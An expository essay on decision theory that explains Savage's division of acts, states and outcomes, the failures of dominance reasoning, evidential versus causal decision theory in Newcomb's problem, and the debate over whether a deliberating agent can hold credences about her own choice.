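# Choice, control and the states of the world in decision theory

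## What are states, and why are they supposed to lie outside the agent's control?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. The theory breaks each choice into acts, states and outcomes. An act, or option, is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be that, together with the act, determines the outcome. An outcome is what happens as a result, and it is what the agent values. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has two acts (take it or leave it), two states (rain or no rain) and four outcomes, including getting soaked and carrying an umbrella on a dry day.

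On the usual understanding, the agent controls her acts but not the states. The philosopher Thoma describes states as conditions outside her control that matter for what she should do. In her example of deciding whether to live on a boat, one such condition is whether the boat is seaworthy. In *Decision Theory*, Joyce (2005) holds that a decision problem is well formed only if the agent does not believe that she can causally influence which state obtains.

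When an agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella, everyone agrees that the rain is outside the agent's control. People disagree about what lies outside the agent's control when something in the world depends on the choice, or when it and the choice both depend on some earlier fact. These disagreements are hard to settle without knowing why states were required to lie outside the agent's control.

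### Savage's scheme

The standard form of the division comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. For Savage, the world is the object the person is concerned about, which can be as small as a single egg. A state is a description of that world that leaves out nothing relevant. The states form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. A set of states is an event. If the world is a dozen eggs, each of them rotten or not, it has 4,096 states, and "exactly one egg is rotten" is an event containing twelve of them.

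In Savage's best-known example, a cook is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, still unbroken, must go into the omelet or go to waste. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
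| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Savage identifies each act with its row. Formally, an act is a function from states to outcomes: a rule that attaches one outcome to every state. If two acts had the same entry in every column, he would see no point in counting them as two. (His theory also asks for preferences over functions of this kind that no real agent could carry out.)

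The agent has a credence in each state, that is, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how much she values it. Savage does not take the credences for granted. He proposes to read them off choices: offer a person a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and if he stakes his chance on the brown egg, he thinks the brown egg more likely to be good than the white one. What Savage then proves, as Joyce explains, is a representation theorem. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there is a set of credences and utilities such that the person ranks acts exactly as if by expected utility, the average of an act's possible utilities weighted by the credences of the states:

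EU(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × u(A, Sₙ)

Here P(S₁) is the credence in the state S₁, and u(A, S₁) is the utility of the outcome of doing A in that state. Only states, and events built out of states, have probabilities in this formula. An act is a function on the states, so it has no probability, and Savage's framework has no way to express the question "how likely am I to do this?" The agent controls only which row she picks, and her values affect that choice only through the outcomes and her beliefs only through the states.

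### Dominance and the exam

Savage's axioms also support the dominance principle, that an agent should choose one act over another if it does better in every state. The agent can apply this principle without assigning any probabilities. Savage motivates the idea behind it with a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing which. Savage calls this the sure-thing principle, and he knew of hardly any other rule of decision, outside logic itself, that people accept so readily.

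Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing without studying at 10, passing after studying at 8, failing without studying at 2 and failing after studying at 0.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 0 |
| Don't study | 10 | 2 |

Not studying is better by 2 in both columns, so by dominance she should not study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons the same way: studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. This reasoning ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose our student has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.2 chance if she does not. Weighting each row by its own chances, studying scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 and not studying scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so she should study.

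Computing expected utilities from the same table, instead of using dominance, would not have helped her. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that in Savage's framework each column has a single probability, which cannot vary with the act. If her credence in passing is p, studying has an expected utility of 8p and not studying has one of 10p + 2(1 − p), or 8p + 2, so not studying comes out ahead by 2 whatever p is.

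The probability p that she should give to passing also depends on how likely she thinks she is to study. If she thinks she is as likely to study as not, p is 0.55; if she is sure she will study, p is 0.9. The pass/fail table therefore requires a credence about the choice it is meant to help her make, and Savage's scheme does not allow such credences.

The algebra behind dominance shows where the argument fails. Subtract the expected utility of an act B from that of an act A, and group the terms by state:

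EU(A) − EU(B) = P(S₁) × [u(A, S₁) − u(B, S₁)] + … + P(Sₙ) × [u(A, Sₙ) − u(B, Sₙ)]

If A does better in every state, every bracket is positive and so is the sum. But the terms can be grouped this way only because each state has the same weight for A as for B. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, bases his version of the principle on this condition. If choosing A instead of B changes the weights, comparing them state by state doesn't prove which is better.

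Dominance reasoning can still give the right answer in such cases. Passing is worth 8 more than failing to the student whether or not she studies, and studying makes either outcome worth 2 less. So she should study exactly when doing so raises her chance of passing by more than 0.25. If studying had raised that chance only from 0.5 to 0.6, she would have done better not to study, and the dominance argument would have reached a true conclusion by bad reasoning.

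Other examples have the same fault. Joyce describes a man at a party who would rather drink than abstain if he is going to have a car accident (−100 against −101) and also if he is not (1 against 0). By dominance, he should drink, but drinking makes the accident more likely. Savage's example of the businessman can fail in the same way. In *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the election to a mayoral one and supposed that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that if the businessman thinks this Democrat would be a disaster for the city, the purchase can be a good deal after the election, whoever has won, but a terrible one before it. Savage's definition of a state does not exclude such cases. His example works because one property deal does not swing a presidential election, which he seems to have taken for granted.

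### Moving the dependence into the states

Jeffrey responded by letting the weights vary with the act. As Schmidtz and Wright describe it, he set a second table beside the table of values, giving the probability of each state given each act. The student in effect used this method to get 7.2 and 3.6 above. Titelbaum, in a textbook chapter also called *Decision Theory*, considers the method an improvement on Savage's because it can handle states that depend probabilistically on acts. But by the standard definition, the probability of passing given study is the probability of studying and passing divided by the probability of studying, so acts must now have probabilities too. Skyrms (1990) calls this an innovation that may provoke varying reactions.

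The other way out keeps Savage's scheme and redraws the columns. The student does not know whether she will pass, and part of what she does not know is how her result depends on her studying. So let the states describe that dependence:

| | Pass either way (0.2) | Pass only with study (0.7) | Fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Don't study | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Each column has one credence, which applies to both rows. Studying scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. Not studying scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.6. These are the same figures as before, but the dominance argument no longer applies, because studying is better by 6 in the middle column.

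The credences come from the chances already given. If she does not study, she passes only in the first column, so that column has 0.2. If she studies, she passes in the first two, which must therefore add up to 0.9. This assumes that studying never causes her to fail. If it could, for example because she would cram all night and sleep through the exam, the table would need a fourth column, "pass only without study". Giving that column some credence (up to 0.1, on these figures) would change the credences in the other columns, but the totals would still be 0.9 for passing if she studies and 0.2 for passing if she does not.

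Savage had used the same device for another purpose. He considers the objection that the cook may not know what her acts would lead to even given the state of the egg, since she may be unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. He answers by splitting the two states into four, pairing each condition of the egg with each answer to that question. He thought it obvious that this works quite generally, though he admitted that a thorough analysis "might not be trivial".

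Schmidtz and Wright give the example of a smoker. If his states are "will get cancer" and "won't get cancer", smoking dominates, since he enjoys it either way. If he uses "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer" instead, smoking no longer dominates. Whether he smokes doesn't affect which of these is true, and the table now shows the question he needs answered.

A redrawn state is a function from acts to outcomes. "Pass only with study" assigns a pass to studying and a fail to not studying. Savage's acts are functions from states to outcomes, so the same table can be read by row as a list of acts or by column as a list of states. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis based his decision theory on such states, which he called dependency hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these as maximally specific propositions about how the things the agent cares about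 do and do not depend causally on what she does now.

One worry about the repair is that there may be no fact about what would happen. If nobody tosses a certain coin, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads, and exam results may be similar. Brian Skyrms's version of the theory allows for this. His states specify the factors the agent cannot influence, and each cell of the table can hold an average over what she can influence. The student's table could then have a single state, in which she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.2 chance if she doesn't. Her cells would be 7.2 for studying and 3.6 for not studying.

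### Three readings of independence

So the states must be independent of the acts, but "independent" is ambiguous. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes logical, probabilistic and causal independence.

A state is *logically* independent of an act if each can hold with or without the other. Pass and fail satisfy this easily, since a student can study and fail, or not study and pass. Logical independence is therefore too weak to catch the mistake in the exam table. It does exclude states that already include the act. Savage lists the entire past, present and future history of the universe among the things a person might be uncertain about, and any such history would say whether the student studies. It could not head a column that runs through both rows. (Savage's stated reason for avoiding so large a world was that it is vague.)

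A state is *probabilistically* independent of an act if supposing that the agent performs the act does not change her credence in the state. It is *causally* independent if the act does not influence whether the state obtains. Pass and fail violate both conditions, because studying helps to cause passing and is therefore evidence of it. The example has so far tacitly assumed that the student's choice gives her no evidence about which of the redrawn columns she is in. Given that assumption, those columns satisfy all three readings, so it makes no difference which one she adopts.

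The requirement that states be independent of the agent's acts can be read probabilistically or causally, and the two readings can disagree. Suppose that diligent people tend to study for an exam and also tend to be people who would pass anyway. Choosing to study would then raise a student's credence that she would pass either way, without making it true. Jeffrey restricted the sure-thing principle to acts that carry no evidence about the state. Pearl calls that "obviously an overkill" and excludes only causal dependence, and Skyrms agrees that Savage's theory gives the right answers once the states lie outside the causal influence of the acts. Evidential decision theory follows the probabilistic reading and weights outcomes by their probability given the act, while causal decision theory follows the causal reading and weights them by what the act would bring about. The exam example doesn't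 settle which theory is right, and philosophers have mostly argued about Newcomb's problem instead, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction.

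## May a prediction of one's own choice be held fixed as a state?

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. She knows all of this and cares only about money.

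Nozick asked readers to imagine enormous confidence in the predictor but gave no figure. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike.

The forecast looks like a good candidate for a state. The agent does not know what it was, and together with her act it determines what she gets:

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
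| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each column, so by dominance she should take both. But Schmidtz and Wright draw a second table for the same choice:

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row dominates the other, so she needs probabilities. Whatever she does, the first column has probability 0.99 and the second 0.01. If her utilities are proportional to money, one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000. Two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, so she should take one box.

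Both tables contain the same four outcomes, and exactly one column is true in each. They differ only in what she holds fixed while comparing her acts. Savage's scheme requires that states lie outside her control, but it provides no other basis for choosing between the tables.

If control is causal, the forecast is outside her control, because the predictor made it yesterday and nothing she does today can alter it. If control is probabilistic, the forecast is within her control, because her credence that the predictor forecast one box is 0.99 if she supposes that she takes one box and 0.01 if she supposes that she takes both. Someone who reads independence probabilistically will therefore say the first table repeats the mistake of the student who held "pass" and "fail" fixed.

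In the second table, by contrast, her choice causally influences whether the predictor is right but is no evidence about it, since the predictor has a 0.99 probability of being right whichever act she chooses. If the forecast was one box, she makes the predictor right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. She has this influence even though she doesn't know which act would make yesterday's forecast come true.

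No other choice of columns passes both tests. If she cannot causally influence the columns, and they fix her winnings once she has acted, they must specify whether the million is in the box, and her choice is evidence about that. The conflict goes away only if the predictor does no better than a coin toss. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000 on either table.

The second table also depends on the predictor being equally accurate about both acts. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with noticing that "right 99% of the time" can instead mean that 99% of the forecasts of each kind come true. Suppose that among 10,000 players the predictor forecasts one box for 100 and two boxes for 9,900. If 99% of each group act as forecast, 99 players from the first group take one box, and so do 99 from the second, so only half of the one-boxers find the million. "The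 predictor is right" would then have a probability of 0.5 given one-boxing and nearly 1 given two-boxing, so it would fail the probabilistic test as well.

### Why evidential decision theory can use either table

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by the formula

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × u(A, Sₙ)

where P(S₁ | A) is the agent's credence in the state S₁ on the supposition that she does A. The letter V, for value, comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who took it to measure how welcome the news of the act would be. On the first table, V gives 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 for one box and 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 for both. These are the figures that the second table gave.

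The two calculations agree because changing the columns only reorders the outcomes within a row, and each outcome keeps its probability. Given that she takes one box, "predicted one box" and "predictor right" are the same possibility, so they have the same probability and lead to the same outcome. Given that she takes both, "predicted one box" is the same possibility as "predictor wrong". The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows that this agreement holds for any partition in which each state, combined with each act, settles everything the agent cares about. She can even leave out states and weight each possible outcome of an act by its probability given the act.

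Jeffrey's version of EDT needs no rule that states be independent of acts, because it weights outcomes by the probabilities of states given each act, which already reflect any dependence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces this to Jeffrey's treatment of both acts and states as propositions, which allows both to have probabilities. The agent must then have credences about her own present choice, which some philosophers think she cannot have.

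EDT would recommend one-boxing even if the predictor were much less accurate. Lewis calculates in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that one-boxing has the higher V whenever it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million. If the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

### How causal decision theory chooses its states

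Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps one weight per column:

U(A) = P(K₁) × u(A, K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) × u(A, Kₙ)

Here the states K₁ to Kₙ must be ones that the agent's act does not causally influence. In Newcomb's problem, they are the predictor's two possible forecasts. If q is the agent's credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing, then one-boxing scores 1,000,000q and two-boxing scores 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing scores $1,000 more whatever q is. *Can you control the past?* takes q to be 1%, which gives $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

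The algebra is the same as in the exam table, where not studying comes out ahead by 2 whatever the credence in passing. CDT's defenders reject the exam calculation but accept the one for Newcomb's problem, because studying helps to cause a pass, while one-boxing does not help to cause the forecast.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of making the causal test precise. Gibbard and Harper (1978) develop one of them from a suggestion Robert Stalnaker made in a 1972 letter to Lewis. They weight an outcome by the probability of the conditional "if she did A, S would hold", instead of the probability of S given A. Her act does not cause the forecast, so "if she took one box, the forecast would have been one box" is true exactly when the forecast was in fact one box, and its probability is q. "If she took both boxes, the forecast would have been one box" also has probability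 q. Since the weight is the same for both acts, the forecast can head a column of the decision table.

"The predictor is right" fails this test. If q is the probability that the forecast was one box, the predictor would be right with probability q if she took one box and 1 − q if she took both. If she is 90% confident that the forecast was two boxes, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. With those weights, the second table gives $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so two-boxing is again ahead by $1,000. The earlier result of $990,000 against $11,000 came from giving the "predictor is right" column a weight of 0.99 in both rows.

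Skyrms's states, as in the exam example, specify only factors the agent cannot influence, and the forecast is one of these. She may influence whether the predictor is right, so that enters only into the value of each cell. If the forecast was one box and she takes both, the predictor is certainly wrong and she gets $1,001,000, so the cells are the same as in the first table.

Lewis's dependency hypotheses state how outcomes depend causally on an agent's acts, and two of them are open in Newcomb's problem. Under the first, the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. Under the second, she would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. The column headed "predictor right" would amount to a third, under which she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. That would be true if someone filled the opaque box after watching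 her choose, but nobody does so in the story. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, takes from Lewis the result that an agent's present acts never causally influence which dependency hypothesis is true, and concludes that she has no control over which one is true.

Armendt counts a fourth version of CDT, by Howard Sobel, and considers the differences between the four philosophically significant, though the theories are broadly similar. None of the differences affects Newcomb's problem.

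An EDT agent can also use dependency hypotheses as her columns, since she can use any partition that settles what she cares about. Wells writes both EDT and CDT this way. In his notation, V weights each hypothesis by P(K | A) and U weights it by P(K), with everything else the same. So the two theories can have the same columns and the same cells, and differ only over whether supposing that she will do A should change the agent's credence in the columns.

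### The missing column

The exam table was repaired with columns such as "pass only with study", and the same can be tried here:

| | Full either way | Full only if she takes one box | Empty either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in the outer columns and $999,000 less in the middle one, so she should take one box if her credence in the middle column is above 0.001. CDT's defenders give that column zero credence, because her choice has no causal effect on what is in the box.

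She might give the middle column a higher probability because she doubts the story. Schmidtz and Wright think that such doubt causes much of the controversy. If the opaque box is at the far end of a stage, the predictor also works as a magician, and someone can be heard moving underneath, a million dollars is a lot to bet on an assurance that her choice makes no difference. They would take one box in that case, and both if they were sure the assurance was true. CDT gives the same advice, since even a slight suspicion of a trapdoor can raise the probability of the middle column above one in a thousand. People who one-box for this reason do not disagree with CDT about how to choose.

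Or she might accept the story and read the "if" differently. It is natural to say, "If she took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the box would be full." Lewis calls such conditionals back-tracking, because they adjust the past to fit the supposed act. On that reading the middle column gets 0.98 and each outer column 0.01 (assuming the box can't be one that would be full if she took both and empty if she took one), and the scores are again 990,000 and 11,000. Lewis says that he and other two-boxers are persuaded only by ordinary counterfactuals, which hold the past fixed. Functional decision theory, a more recent rival to both theories, puts credence in the middle column for a different reason, which concerns how the predictor arrives at the forecast.

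### Good news and good results

Philosophers have not settled the question. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. Decision theorists leaned further towards two boxes in an earlier survey, examined in the forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, with 19 of 31 favouring two boxes and 8 favouring one.

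Two-boxers often argue from cases without a predictor. Schmidtz and Wright retell one from Nozick, in which Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease whose gene also inclines people to academic life. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but considers becoming an athlete because that would be evidence that Tom is his father. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since Joe's choice cannot change who his father was.

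*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a version with numbers. A gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. If her credence in getting cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't, V is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. An agent who maximizes V would therefore abstain, giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about her genes.

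Ellery Eells replied on behalf of EDT that such an agent has more evidence than these figures take into account. If the gene works through her desires, and she already knows that she wants to smoke, then smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes. Her credence in cancer is the same given either act, so V is higher for smoking. Eells thought that the same reasoning leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The reply is plausible for smoking, where a person can notice the craving, but weaker for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may have relied on something about the agent that she cannot observe in herself. If, as the problem is usually understood, her credence in the million still differs by 0.98 between the two acts after all her introspection, V is still higher for taking one box.

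The textbook chapter also imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would earn the agent more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. So the agent already knows what the friend will advise, but according to EDT she should ignore it.

An EDT agent should even pay to stay uninformed. Wells considers a variant in which the agent can look into the opaque box for free but must pay a fee to choose without looking. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because once she knows the contents her choice is no longer evidence about them. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look if the predictor is right 90% of the time, and up to $979,000 ($990,000 less $11,000) if it is right 99% of the time. A one-boxer can answer that agents who take the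 friend's advice nearly always find the box empty.

### If two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich?

The best-known argument for one-boxing starts from that answer. One-boxers usually leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. If the aim was to get money, the one-boxers seem to have chosen better.

The argument is sometimes put in terms of average returns: one-boxing has the higher expected return, and it is rational to choose the option with the highest. Wells objects that this expected return is V, so the second premise assumes that EDT is correct. He prefers to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer on average, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

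CDT's defenders offer another explanation. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about having a million, since there was none in the box when they chose. He agrees with Gibbard and Harper that the predictor rewards irrationality, but says "pre-rewards" would be more exact because the money is in place before anyone acts irrationally. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe tells the one-boxer Erica that the comparison isn't fair because Erica "had more money in front of" her. On this view, every two-boxer did as well as she could. One who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing if she had taken only the opaque box, whereas a one-boxer who finds $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both.

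Wells supports the reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if the player looks blue-eyed. If blue-eyed players tend to take one box and others tend to take both, the one-boxers will be far richer. Nobody would conclude that they chose well, because they had better opportunities and wasted $1,000 each time.

Bluecomb shows that a group can be richer without having chosen better, but not that this happens in Newcomb's problem. As Wells notes, a player who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the box from her choice, so an EDT agent would also take both. To extend the point to Newcomb's problem, he supposes that the predictor scans brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have, and argues that this property has the same role as blue eyes. But the player doesn't know whether she has the property, and her choice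 is evidence about it, which an EDT agent thinks is a relevant difference.

The argument from riches would also count against EDT if being richer on average proved that a way of choosing was rational. In the variant where players can look inside for free, a player who looks and then takes only the opaque box, whatever she sees, will on average be richer than the EDT agent, who has paid not to look. Yet Wells calls such a player insane and expects general agreement that someone who sees an empty box should take the $1,000, as an EDT agent would.

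The two sides make different assumptions about control. The two-boxer assumes that the agent controls only whether she adds $1,000 to a sum that is already settled. On this view, we should judge her choice by comparing what she got with what she would have got by choosing otherwise with the same amount in the box. The one-boxer compares her with people who chose otherwise, most of whom had a different amount in the box. That is the right comparison if the choice is between a million and a thousand, which is how Lewis says one-boxers see it. One-boxers need only claim that what the agent should expect to find in the box varies with what she does, not that she can change the past.

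Lewis had hoped to show that even one-boxers must admit that a predictor can make rational people poor, and he concluded that he couldn't. Suppose the predictor instead announces a million for anyone who is about to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If the agent believes the announcement, that choice becomes strong evidence of a million, so EDT counts it as rational and the new game is impossible. A two-boxer can know in advance that the predictor will reward the choice she thinks irrational, but an EDT agent can never be in that position. Lewis called the result a standoff. His proof requires the agent to be uncertain what she will do, because otherwise the probability of the million given the act she has ruled out is undefined.

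Wells tries to break the standoff with a game in which every player has the same chance of getting a good box. A fair coin decides whether the box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has forecast which she will do and set a light, which is on if the box holds the check and the forecast was "free", and off if it holds the invoice and the forecast was "pay". In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides whether the light is on. The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

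Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong, and that an EDT agent sees the light on. If she pays for the box, the forecast was "pay". With that forecast, the light would be off if the box held the invoice, so it must hold the check, and she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the invoice, and her expected gain is about $2,667, so she pays. She also pays if the light is off, because her expected loss is then about $3,667, compared with a certain loss of $4,000 if she takes the box for free. Before looking, though, she would rather take the box for free, which gains her $1,000 on average, while paying loses her $2,000. She can foresee that she will pay if she looks, so she gives up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 a game on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains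 $1,000 on average.

The riches argument now counts against EDT. On either reading of control, an EDT agent can't use the two-boxer's excuse and say that the CDT agent was given better boxes. The coin toss determines the box's contents before the predictor does anything, so they are causally independent of the player's choice. Before she sees the light, they are also probabilistically independent of it, since the probability that the box contains the check is 0.5 whether or not she will pay.

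The EDT agent can say that she loses only because she cannot commit in advance to looking at the light and then taking the box for free. If she could, she would, and she would do as well as anyone. Wells replies that the CDT agent cannot commit in advance either, and still makes money.

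## Can an agent give a probability to a choice it is still making?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has a credence in the forecast usually has one in her own choice too. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let a be her credence that she will take one box. Her credence that the forecast was one box must then be 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a). If that credence is 0.5, a is 0.5. If it is 0.01, a is 0, so she is certain, before she has finished deciding, that she will take both boxes.

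An act credence is an agent's credence in an act she is now deciding about. Several philosophers think that a rational agent cannot have act credences while she deliberates, which Isaac Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of this crowding-out thesis. On the weak form, an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, while on the strong form she gives them no probabilities at all. Many have supported the weak form, including Jeffrey. Wolfgang Spohn (1977) defended the strong form in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Levi argued for it from 1989 on, and Itzhak Gilboa later defended a version of it.

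In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers Rabinowicz's weak form slightly too strong. An agent can be certain that she will choose one of her options. Also, an event with probability 0 can still be possible. For example, the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses could fail to approach one half, although the probability of this is 0. Levi's own weak form requires only that she regard each option as a serious possibility.

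The thesis usually covers only the choice the agent is making now. Levi lets her predict her later choices just as she predicts other people's. Rabinowicz gives a game that shows why she may need to. If the first player stops at once, both players get 9. If she continues and the second player stops, both get 0. If he continues too, she moves again, and both get 10 if she continues and 0 if she stops. Continuing at the start makes sense only if she expects to continue at the end. The philosopher Frederic Schick nevertheless extends the weak form of the thesis to future choices. Spohn once considered doing the same for the strong form, but by 1999 he allowed credences about future acts.

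### Bets on one's own acts

Savage proposed to infer credences from choices, and the simplest choice for this purpose is a bet. Suppose someone will pay up to 90 for a bet that returns 200 if it rains, and will sell the same bet for anything above 90. Her betting rate for rain is the price divided by the stake, or 0.45, which theorists who define credences by bets take to be her credence in rain. The rate should stay the same if the stake doubles, as long as the sums are small, and her rates for rain and no rain should add up to 1. If they didn't, a bookmaker could combine bets she thinks fair into a package that loses her money whether or not it rains.

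Bets on one's own acts don't work like this. Suppose an agent is choosing between A, which is worth 10 to her, and B, which is worth 8. Someone offers her a bet on one of these acts. She gives up q times the stake S to take the bet and receives S if she does the act, with all amounts measured in utility.

If the bet is on A, she can accept it and do A, which gives her 10 + S(1 − q). This is more than 10 whenever q is below 1, so she will accept at any such rate. If the bet is on B, she can accept it and do B, which gives her 8 + S(1 − q). This is more than the 10 she can get without betting if S(1 − q) is more than 2, that is, if q is below 1 − 2/S.

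| Stake | Limit for a bet on A | Limit for a bet on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The limits add up to more than 1, and the limit for B rises with the stake. It also depends on how much she likes B. If B were worth 9, the limit at a stake of 4 would be 0.75. So the limit for B does not seem to measure how likely she thinks she is to do B.

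There is also no single rate at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell. If she sells a bet on A, she receives qS now and owes S if she does A. She can then do B and have 8 + qS, which is more than 10 if q is above 2/S. At a stake of 20, she would therefore be willing either to buy or to sell a bet on A at any rate between 0.1 and 1.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why a bet doesn't measure an agent's credence in an act she is still choosing. A bet on rain pays off according to something she doesn't control, but a bet on her own act adds a reward to one of her options, so her response shows which option she prefers once the reward is included. They conclude that credences about one's own acts have no place in Frank Ramsey's 1926 model, which defines credences by choices among gambles.

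In Spohn's version of the argument, an agent's willingness to bet on an act depends on her net gain, not on the betting rate. Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain to do the act once she has bet on it. At a stake of 20 and a rate of 0.85, the bet on B costs 17. She ends up with 11 if she then does B, but with −7 if she does A. To prefer this gamble to a sure 10, she must be more than 94% confident that she will do B after betting on it. She could be certain of that if she were certain of her own rationality. But then, provided she can work out which act is rational, she is also certain what she will do, which the weak form of the thesis excludes.

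The argument does not require certainty. If the offer of a bet on B makes the agent think she is more likely to do B, her response to the offer cannot measure the credence she had before it. Rabinowicz worries that this would also rule out credences about future acts, because a bet on what she will do next year gives her a reason to do it. He considers bets that she will forget as soon as she has placed them, which would give her no motive later. This does not help with a bet on a present choice, because she has no time to forget the bet before she chooses.

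Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, likewise traces the problem to Levi's model of how to measure belief. He thinks the problem with bets makes act credences hard to measure, but not incoherent.

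Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal an act credence. The agent agrees to the stake and price of a bet on A with no idea whether the other party will make her buy the bet or sell it. If her credence in A is 0.7 and the stake is 10, the expected value at a price of 6 is 1 if she buys and −1 if she sells. If she guards against the worse case, she will agree only to a price of 7, where the expected value is 0 either way. Since she doesn't know which side she will be on, agreeing gives her no reason to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, and that under Levi's own rule for choosing in those conditions she would decline. The arrangement ties act credences to a possible disposition to bet, but nobody could use it to measure them.

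### Would certainty leave anything to choose?

Levi argues that if betting rates are credences, the limit of 1 for bets on A means that the agent is certain she will do A. By the weak form of the thesis, B is then no longer open to her. In every decision, the only options available would then be those the agent could rationally choose, and the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi says, she should not have act credences of the kind that determine betting rates and expected values. He thinks she could have some other kind without contradiction, but he considers these "a useless epiphenomenon".

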